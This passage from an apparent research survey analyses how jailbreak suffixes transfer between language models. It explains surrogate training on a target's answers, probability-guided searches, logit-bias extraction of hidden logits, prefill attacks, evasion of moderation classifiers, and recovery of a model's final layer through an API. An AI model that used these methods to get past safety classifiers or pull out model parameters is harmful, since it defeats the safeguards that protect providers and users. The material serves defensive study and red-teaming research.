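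This experiment doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning protects a closed model from suffixes made by an attacker who knows only its public base. Du and colleagues trained these adapters specifically to defeat suffix searches. The training plants traps around 100 rare tokens, so a search tends either to get stuck or to end with a suffix that contains one of those tokens, which the defender can recognise. Companies that fine-tune a model for customer service don't normally train it this way.

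The zero calls for some caution because Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gives a harmful answer and the defender can't trace the suffix. When they ran a transfer-oriented attack directly on the adapted models, it got harmful answers in 91 of 300 cases, but they traced all 91, so the reported success rate was zero. Suffixes made on the original models have no particular reason to contain the rare tokens, so their zero may well be genuine. A count of harmful answers would make it more convincing.

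### The refusal direction

If transfer is this uneven, it would help to know what a successful suffix does inside a model. Much of the work on this relies on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers record the activation of the last token before the answer begins, once for many harmful requests and once for many harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

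v = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. So v captures something that helps determine whether the model answers.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used v to study which suffixes transfer. Let a be the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. They measured three things:

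- Refusal connectivity, a · v, is how far the plain request already points in the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, a · v − a′ · v, is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to v.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and v is (1, 0). If a is (3, 1) and a′ is (1, 2), the refusal connectivity is 3, the suffix push is 3 − 1 = 2, and the orthogonal shift is 2 − 1 = 1.

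The experiment covered four small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B. For each model, GCG made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, 10,000 in all. The researchers then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged the answers, and in a check it agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time.

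Suffix push was the best predictor of success on three of the four models. When it was one standard deviation higher and the other measures were average, the odds of success were 21 to 37 times as high on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2, and about three times as high on Llama 3.2. Requests with high refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak, especially on Vicuna, where connectivity mattered more than suffix push. On Llama 3.2, the effect of connectivity was too small to be statistically significant. Orthogonal shift mattered less. After adjustment for the other two measures, it increased the odds of success on two models and reduced them on the other two.

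A suffix made for one request works only slightly better on similar requests than on others. Similarity between the requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. The three measures based on the refusal direction accounted for 50% to 69% on three of the models and 19% on Llama 3.2.

Suffix push may be more a sign of a suffix's success than an explanation of it, because the researchers measure it just before the model starts to answer, when the suffix has already had most of its effect. Ball and colleagues therefore also changed GCG's objective to reward suffixes with a stronger push. On Llama 3.2, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.4% when the reward was too strong. They also reworded requests to change their refusal connectivity, which had a weak effect in the expected direction. These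 experiments support a modest causal role for the refusal direction.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines how a suffix gets this influence. The researchers optimized 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. Transformers pass information between tokens through attention. When the researchers blocked attention between the suffix and the chat markers just before the answer, almost every jailbreak failed. In successful attacks, the suffix supplied most of what reached those markers, and the harmful request supplied very little. The suffixes that worked on the most requests dominated the markers most strongly. This fits the results on suffix push, since the refusal direction also comes from activations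 just before the answer. But Ben-Tov and colleagues studied success across requests within one model, as did Ball and colleagues in most of their analysis.

The evidence on transfer between models is much more limited. Ball and colleagues tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen, and from Qwen on Llama 3.2. The Llama 3.2 suffixes transferred better, and suffix push again predicted which would work. Too few of the Qwen suffixes succeeded to show any pattern. The researchers describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two, so suffixes strong enough for a resistant model may transfer easily to a less resistant one. One pair of models can't establish this, and Meade and colleagues found no such advantage with preference-optimised surrogates.

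An attacker cannot compute the push on a closed model, because doing so requires the model's activations, which no ordinary API returns. The attacker can only measure the push on a surrogate and hope that the target reacts in the same way.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

The refusal direction is a pattern inside one model, and another model may store the same information quite differently, so it is a little surprising that suffixes transfer at all. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain this by separating attacks that change the input from attacks that change a model's internal representation of it.

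Their argument starts with a simple network, f(x) = w · φ(x). The function φ turns the input into a list of H numbers, the representation, and w holds the weights that turn this list into an output. Now take a second network that computes exactly the same outputs but stores its representation in a different form:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

Q is any invertible matrix. It cancels out when the second network computes its output, so both networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones. An attacker who instead adds δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which usually differ.

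If the representation has two numbers and w is (1, 0), adding (1, 0) to the representation raises the output by 1. If the second network stores the two numbers in the opposite order, its weights are (0, 1), and adding (1, 0) does not change its output.

When the representation consists of many numbers, an accidental match is very unlikely. If Q is a random rotation and the representation has H numbers, the effect on the second network is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction. For H = 4,096, the size of the representation in the smallest LLaMA model of 2023, the ratio is about 1.2%.

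The proof does more to explain why representation attacks fail to transfer than why suffixes succeed. It assumes that two networks have identical outputs, which guarantees that an input attack on one also works on the other. Real chat models give different answers to the same request, and a suffix transfers only where they happen to respond to it in the same way. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

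Their experiments mostly fit the argument. Their representation attack on language models used soft prompts, lists of numbers that the attacker feeds into the model in place of tokens. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on independently developed models with representations of the same size. The attack's results also varied a lot between runs on the model it was made for, which makes the failures a little less informative.

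Soft prompts transferred when the models' representations were similar. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on three datasets and saved 13 versions during training. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between the versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. So ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model close enough to its base for even a fragile attack to transfer. This makes it more likely that the traps in Du and colleagues' adapters, rather than further training itself, broke the transfer, though a comparison between soft prompts and suffixes is only weak evidence.

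Users of an API can't send soft prompts, but they can often send images. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that images altered to jailbreak one vision-language model seemed not to work on others, and so did Rando and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues argue that in many such models an image behaves like a change to the representation, because each model has its own separately trained component that converts images into numbers for the language model. Text suffixes did transfer between the same kinds of models. Gupta and colleagues ran GCG on two vision-language models at a time and tried each suffix, without an image, on 14 others. The same suffix could work on every request to one model and on none to another. Transfer seemed strongest between models whose language models came from the same family.

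### Suffixes beside other attacks

Du and colleagues also tried suffixes optimized on their three original models, without adapters, on closed models. GPT-4o scored the answers, and only the highest score counted as a success.

| Suffixes made on | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1% | 2% | 3% |

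Vicuna's suffixes had worked on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5 in 2023, and here they worked on 2%. Part of the fall may come from changes that OpenAI made to the model, but the judge, the requests, the search method and the version of Vicuna also changed. The three targets were already old or small by 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about that year's leading models. The choice of surrogate still matters a great deal, though, since suffixes from Llama 3 worked seven times as often as Vicuna's against GPT-3.5 Turbo and nearly four times as often against GPT-4.1 Mini.

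Searches that get feedback from the target have done far better. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 100% success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with the random search guided by the target's own token probabilities. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the random search also used a handwritten prompt and could restart several times. Even so, the gap is too wide to be explained by the judge alone, and an attacker who can get useful feedback has little reason to rely on a suffix optimized on another model.

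Suffix transfer still has the clear advantage that the attacker does nearly all the work out of the provider's sight. In the 2023 experiment, most target models received at most four inputs per request, and the attacker needed no probabilities or scores from the target. That makes a ready-made suffix a sensible first attempt when queries are expensive or the provider is watching for suspicious ones. The 30-second rewordings suggest that it can also be a good starting point for a person.

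But a suffix made on a surrogate is not optimized against the safeguard classifiers around a closed model. Du and colleagues tested how well such classifiers catch a suffix attack that uses the protected model's own weights. Without a classifier, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Qwen, 38% to Llama 3 and 81% to Vicuna. With the open-weight classifier WildGuard checking the inputs, it succeeded on at most 1%. With an older Llama Guard classifier, it succeeded on 20% to 49%. The attack was not designed to evade either classifier. Nasr and colleagues' search did get past filters, but it had access to their confidence scores, which an attacker who only sends finished suffixes does not have.

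Defenders can use transfer too. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) first send each incoming prompt to much smaller language models and check the answers with a safeguard classifier. A prompt that jailbreaks the large model has a fair chance of making a small one misbehave too. To test this, they used GCG and two other methods to make 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large open-weight models, then collected more than four million answers from six models with a billion parameters or fewer. Transfer rates varied, but harmful and harmless prompts produced clearly different proportions of unsafe answers.

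The system missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than a classifier that reads only the prompt, and it still handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The standard deviation of the improvement was 32.9%, about as large as the average, so the improvement must have been small or absent in some of the combinations. This unevenness is less of a problem for a defender than for an attacker, because several small models can each answer the same prompt many times before the large model sees it.

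## Similar data, architectures and alignment training as attacker knowledge

One explanation for why jailbreaks transfer between language models is that companies train their models on much the same web text, use the same transformer architecture and follow similar alignment recipes. If that is right, an attacker who owns one model already knows a good deal about the others.

In the notation of the tuple, the attacker owns a model built from (D′, X′, f′), with weights w′, and lets it stand for the target:

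D̂ = D′, X̂ = X′, f̂ = f′, ŵ = w′

This takes no queries. Biggio and Roli's point that an attacker's knowledge is never zero requires only rough guesses about the target, but the argument here is that the guesses are good. It could fail if similar training doesn't produce similar models, though their weights need not be identical, or if similar models don't break on the same jailbreaks.

### What models share in training

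Nobody outside the companies can check how much the training data of the leading closed models overlaps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, suggests three plausible reasons why such models might be alike. Their developers all train on large parts of the public internet, reinforcement learning from human feedback may push the models towards similar ideas of helpfulness, and all of them are transformers.

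Alignment data can overlap too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built two different sets of safety training examples entirely from public collections. Two developers could easily end up with the same examples, though we can't tell from this how often they do.

Models also become more alike when one is trained on another's answers, as Vicuna was on ChatGPT's. Companies have reportedly trained on rivals' answers on a much larger scale, and such connections may never become public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but such close agreement suggests one.

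### Similar mistakes and similar answers

Most pairs of models are much less alike than that, but still more alike than expected by chance. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture.

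Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. Accuracy also complicates comparisons, since two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

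The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models each get 90% of four-option questions right, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Goel and colleagues found that κ rises as models become more capable.

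If this also holds for jailbreaks, the strong open-weight models of 2026 should be better surrogates for closed models than Vicuna was. But these mistakes were on exam questions, and neither study tested whether the models fail on the same harmful requests.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* covers closed models from three companies. Their errors on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even two forecasters who picked their probabilities at random would have positively correlated errors.

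The evidence from open-ended answers also depends on the baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan, and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

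For a harder comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the original score came from answering the same request. Some convergence remained, since pairs scoring above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time included a river. However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study included human answers for comparison.

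### Converging representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a deeper reason for such similarities. It argues that as models grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. For example, as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as close together and which as far apart. If representations converge, a weakness in how one model represents a request may well exist in others.

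*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Many similarity scores rise by chance when representations contain more numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with many layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

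The correlation with the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure that compares whole representations, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure that compares only which inputs are nearest neighbours. These results compare language models with vision models, so they are only indirect evidence about two chatbots.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) adds that language models with random weights are more similar than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). It concludes that a substantial part of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes models differ. But it used the kind of measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so some of the 0.864 may be an artefact. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that such scores may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation. Either way, similarity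 is useful to an attacker as long as it predicts which jailbreaks will transfer.

### Twenty open models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt succeeds if the highest score is at least 0.5.

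To measure the similarity of two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the result wouldn't depend on how the models refuse. They recorded each model's representation of the last token of every prompt, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Each entry in these lists is a link between two prompts, and

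similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in either model)

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, the two lists together contain 150 different neighbours, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. By Gröger and colleagues' formula for chance, unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100, a similarity of about 0.005. Measures of this kind still showed similarity between models after Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance.

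Angell and colleagues next asked how well a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicts its success on another, the target. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success ranked above every failure. They averaged the AUROC over both directions, with each model in a pair serving once as the source.

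Among the 380 pairs, those with very similar models never had a low AUROC. Some pairs of dissimilar models had a high one, so similarity doesn't seem to be necessary for transfer. In an extreme example from Cai and colleagues, a jailbreak made for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters also worked on a model with 125 million. When Angell and colleagues looked only at models with at least 14 billion parameters, AUROC rose more steadily with similarity.

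The figure of 380 pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence because it counts each pair twice, once in each direction. Similarity and averaged AUROC are the same in both directions, so there are only 190 distinct pairs. The clearest trend is among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there are only six of these, which form 15 pairs. In three of those pairs, both models are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. With only three model families, it is hard to tell whether similarity itself matters or mostly reflects that two models belong to the same family.

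Similarity may also be a proxy for something else the models share. Two weakly aligned models may fail on the same prompts because almost any attack works on them. Similar ability could also lead models to fail on the same prompts, since some of the 33 strategies encode the request, and a model that can't decode it won't give a harmful answer. Comparing similar and dissimilar pairs of models with equal ability and resistance would help separate these explanations.

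### Surrogates trained on harmless answers

Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity between models directly. They took three pairs of models from different families and, in each pair, trained a student model on the target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The student also trained on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The target never received a harmful request during training.

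Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. In one pair it rose from 0.28 to 0.42 (from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59), and in the other two it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. After training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the target than those that had been strong on the student before training. This was true of both the fixed set of prompts and new suffixes that the researchers optimized on the student with GCG.

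This is better evidence than the comparison of the 20 models, because the same student became a better surrogate. But there were only three pairs, and the training could have helped for reasons other than making the student resemble that particular target. A student trained on a third model's answers would be a useful comparison. Each query in this test looks like ordinary use, but the attacker needs 52,000 of them, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker can learn without querying the target.

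Mu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, had already tried the method on closed models. They used 50 harmful requests with three attempts each, and a safeguard classifier as the judge. GCG suffixes made on the chat version of Llama 3 8B never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the surrogate had trained on 1,000 of the target's answers, they worked on 46% of the requests, and after 20,000 answers on 92%. (The classifier flagged 78 of the 20,000 instructions as harmful, so the training set was almost but not entirely harmless.)

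The same procedure barely worked against GPT-4o mini, where GCG's success rate reached 2%. A second attack, which evolves human-written jailbreaks, raised its success rate against that model from 30% to 50%, but only from 3% to 5% on another set of more specific requests.

The choice of surrogate mattered just as much. Mu and colleagues trained four other models on the same 20,000 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. GCG succeeded on at least 96% of the requests to each of these surrogates, but the suffixes never worked on the target. One of the four was the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained to refuse, so GCG had little refusal to overcome. That can't explain why the suffixes found on the chat version of Llama 2 7B also failed. Training a surrogate on the target's answers can evidently make it much better, but an attacker can't count on it.

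### The same data in separate training runs

The 20 models that Angell and colleagues compared differ in data, architecture and alignment all at once. Chang and colleagues separated some of these factors by training many small models under controlled conditions. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they used three base models with a billion parameters, each from a separate pretraining run. They gave every base model the same alignment training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models with the same architecture.

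The researchers sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each model 20 times and recorded how often the model didn't refuse. They then compared the models prompt by prompt.

| What the two models share besides architecture and alignment recipe | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the second model | Non-refusal rate on the second model, relative to the first, for the first model's most effective tenth of prompts |
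|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. The correlations are corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers.

Knowing the target's exact pretraining data, and even training a model on them, raised the correlation by only 0.032, while sharing the pretraining run raised it by a further 0.173. Suciu and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of this kind in their image classifier. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same data, data order and starting weights, the correlation was still only 0.844. The pretraining data did account for about half of the variation in how often models broke overall, though with wide uncertainty.

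A model from the same training run as the target is therefore much more useful to an attacker than one built to the same description. An attacker who has the public base model of a fine-tuned target has such a model. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that this attacker can use the base model's representations to predict which jailbreaks will transfer to the fine-tuned version. The prediction worked for versions that the researchers had held out, including one fine-tuned on mathematics.

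The last column matters most for an attacker who only wants some jailbreak to work. The prompts that worked best on one model lost only about 7% of their effect on a model from another run, and about 8% if the data differed too. Many of these prompts probably work on almost any model of this kind. When Chang and colleagues removed the general strength of each jailbreak template and the general difficulty of each request from a subset of the prompts, the difference between sharing a run and sharing only data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The models seem to share largely a weakness to strong jailbreaks in general.

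The models were small, and the judge often missed refusals. Its average non-refusal rate was 53%, while an audit with human labels suggested 28%. Missed refusals count as false successes on both models, which probably makes the drop in attack success from one run to another look smaller than it is. The prompts were also ready-made, and suffixes optimized on a single model may depend more on that model's peculiarities than ready-made prompts do.

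### Diversity as a defence

If attackers benefit from similar models, defenders could make their models differ. Reordering the alignment examples is easy but changes almost nothing (the correlation was 0.984). A new pretraining run changes more. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. However, Chang and colleagues cite pretraining runs for models with 7 billion parameters that each took about 15,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and the leading models are far larger. A model from a new run may also need its own safety testing, because the old results don't fully apply.

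The benefit depends on how the defender uses the second model. If it simply replaces the first, the attacker's best prompts still mostly work. The defender could instead run both and answer only if neither refuses. Let m be the average success rate of a set of jailbreaks on each model, s the standard deviation of the success rate from one jailbreak to the next, and r the correlation between the models. If chance affects the two answers independently, the average probability of getting past both is

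m² + r × s²

Suppose that m is 0.5 and s is 0.3. Two models from the same run, with r at 0.984, would let through 33.9% of attempts. Two from separate runs, with r at 0.811, would let through 32.3%, and different data would lower this to 32.0%. Most of the drop from 50% comes from adding a second model, even one from the same run. Completely unrelated weaknesses would lower the figure to 25%, but none of the models in the experiment came close to that. An attacker who sends only the strongest jailbreaks would do better than any of these averages.

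A less demanding option is to make a small part of the system unusual, as Du and colleagues did with adapters that stopped adversarial suffixes from transferring. Angell and colleagues recommend safeguard classifiers outside the model, which developers can update separately. The homogeneity argument is weakest for these classifiers, because attackers can't learn from their own similar language model which classifiers surround a closed one or what thresholds they use.

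Those classifiers may still share the model's weaknesses, as NIST warns. Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The models were judging exam answers rather than jailbreaks, but a defender still has reason to choose a checker that makes different mistakes from the model it checks. A checker from another company may still make similar mistakes, as the Google and Writer models show, so the defender would have to test both on the same inputs.

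## What an API reveals with each answer

An attacker who relies on the similarity between models doesn't need to see any answers from the target. Most people who attack an API-served model do see its answers, and researchers call nearly all of them black-box attackers, whether they get a list of probabilities from each query or only a yes or no. With the right kind of answer and enough queries, an attacker can work out some of the target's parameters.

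### From one bit to every logit

The table runs from the poorest feedback to the richest.

| Feedback | What it shows | Where an attacker might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged or not | Whether a safeguard classifier objected | A moderation service that returns only a flag |
| Refusal or answer | Whether the target complied | A product that replaces every refusal with one fixed message |
| Full text | How far the target complied, or how it worded its refusal | An ordinary chatbot |
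| Written reasoning | What the model considered before it answered | Some reasoning models, in full or in summary |
| Top token probabilities | How likely the few most likely tokens were at each step | GPT-4o's API in 2024 |
| All logits | The score of every token at every step | An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer |

The more detailed kinds of output mostly include the information in the less detailed ones. Anyone who has all the logits can calculate the top probabilities, and anyone who can read the full text can see whether it is a refusal. Written reasoning fits this order less well, partly because the logits of an answer don't show what the model wrote before it. A person or a language model can also interpret the reasoning, but a simple search program needs numbers. A classifier may return a score instead of a flag, and that score can be more useful to such a program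 than a page of text.

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks and presents a similar scale for image classifiers. The scale has three levels: the top label alone, scores for the few most likely labels, and scores for every label. The paper also classifies attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input, how much data the attacker starts with, and how closely that data matches the target's training data. Its scheme therefore includes the feedback and the quality of D̂, which the tuple (D, X, f, w) leaves out. The scale has no level for text or reasoning, because an image classifier produces neither.

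### Why a score helps more than a label

If an API returns a score with each answer, an attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief may have to try all of them if the lock only opens or stays shut. If the lock also showed how many dials were right, the thief could set one dial at a time and would need at most 40 tries.

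Suppose a language model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001%, and a small change to the attacker's suffix raises it to 0.01%. The model will almost certainly refuse both times, so the attacker can't tell from the text that the change helped. But the log-probability has risen from −11.5 to −9.2, so a search that uses it can keep the change and build on it. The best token for one position depends on the tokens in all the others, so the search gains less from this feedback than it would if each position could be solved separately.

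Labels are most informative near the boundary between success and failure. Lowd and Meek's spammer began with one message that the filter blocked and one that it let through. Attackers who see only an image classifier's labels usually start from an image that already gets the label they want, then gradually make it look more like the original. This works because they want the change to be small. The method is much less useful for jailbreaks, where an input that already works is the finished attack.

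An attacker who gets only text can partly compensate by having another language model score each answer, as Nasr and colleagues' search attacker did. These scores are rough, and two identical refusals will get the same score.

Richer feedback helps an attacker only if the attack uses it well. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for scores on the top few labels, although most real services return such scores. They adapted a stronger method to this setting, gave it the top label's score and allowed it 100,000 queries. It did better than the published attack but mostly did worse than one that used only the label. An attacker who gets the score can always ignore it, so the result reflects how little work had gone into attacks that use scores in this setting. Researchers therefore can't rank two kinds of access by comparing one attack for each.

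### Attacks guided by probabilities

In 2024, two teams used token probabilities to attack OpenAI's models directly. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, noticed that GCG needs the target's gradients only to shortlist token swaps, and can choose among them using only the probability of the desired output. So they made the shortlist with a small open-weight model and used the target's API to choose from it.

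The researchers tried to make a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo produce 574 harmful strings word for word. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of them for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for up to 20 cents. In the same paper, suffixes optimized only on a surrogate never made four small open-weight models produce such strings. But probabilities don't fully explain the attack's success, since a carefully chosen starting point produced 28% of the strings before the search began, and with random starting points the attack succeeded on only 2 of 20.

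Hayase and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's moderation classifier, which returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds for flagging a text, and the attackers didn't need them, because they could simply push the scores down. After 2,000 requests, each scoring up to 32 texts, they had a suffix that kept 99.2% of new harmful strings from being flagged. (About a third of the strings had passed without any suffix.)

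Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, adapted their attack to what each API offered. Their handwritten prompt was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so only their result on GPT-4o depended on probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models returned no probabilities, which ruled out the random search. But Anthropic's API let users write the beginning of the model's answer, and the team used this to reach a 100% attack success rate on most of the Claude models they tested. (On Claude 2.1, the judge counted several harmless answers as successes.) Withholding probabilities did little to protect those models because writing the beginning of the answer was an easier attack. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, its Claude Fable models now reject such requests with an error.

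### Reading the numbers that an API hides

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, which often didn't include the token an attacker cared about. But the API also had a setting called logit bias that let users add a number of their choice to any token's logit. Developers use it to make a model favour or avoid certain words. An attacker could use it to raise any token into the top five, then subtract the number they had added.

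Let R be the token that was most likely anyway, and add a bias B to token i. If yᵢ and y_R are the log-probabilities that the API now returns for the two tokens, their original logits differ by

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

With a bias of 20, for example, the API might return −0.1 for token i and −2.4 for R. The difference is 2.3, so token i's logit was originally 17.7 below R's (2.3 − 20 = −17.7). Without the bias, token i was about 50 million times less likely than R, and the API would not have listed it.

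Each query can do this for four tokens, since R takes the fifth place. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, getting the full set of logits after a single prompt takes 25,000 queries. Removing log-probabilities from the answers doesn't stop the method. The attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the gap. Carlini and colleagues did this with 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five log-probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, a 2025 paper on recovering hidden prompts, describes a similar search for use with OpenAI's API. So an API that returns only text can still reveal probabilities if users have enough control over how the model picks its tokens.

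### From answers to parameters

Carlini and colleagues wanted the logits so they could recover part of the model, the matrix W that turns the hidden state g(p) into logits. The hidden state has h numbers, where h is the model's width. Because h is usually far smaller than the vocabulary, the logits can't vary freely.

Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. If the hidden state is (a, b), let W turn it into the logits (a, b, a + b). An attacker who knows none of this sends three prompts and gets these logits:

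- (1, 2, 3) for the first prompt
- (3, 1, 4) for the second
- (2, 5, 7) for the third

The last answer is 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. All the answers lie on the same plane, so every further answer will also be a combination of the first two. Because those two are independent, the attacker can conclude that the width is 2.

In general, the attacker collects the logits for n prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix whose columns are the n hidden states, then

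Q = W · H

The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. It can't exceed h, because W has only h columns. With more than h varied prompts, it almost always equals h.

Computers round their numbers, so no real answer is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore calculates Q's singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. For the toy model they are 10.6, 2.3 and 0, and rounding would turn the 0 into a tiny positive number. The attacker looks for the sharpest drop and counts the values before it. For five of six open-weight models with known widths, this count was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

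The same calculation recovers W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, but not W itself. As in Gupta and colleagues' argument about internal representations, another model could use W · G as its last layer and still give the same answers to every prompt. In the toy model, the attacker learns which plane the answers lie on but can't tell which two numbers the model uses for each point on it.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models in early 2024.

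| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

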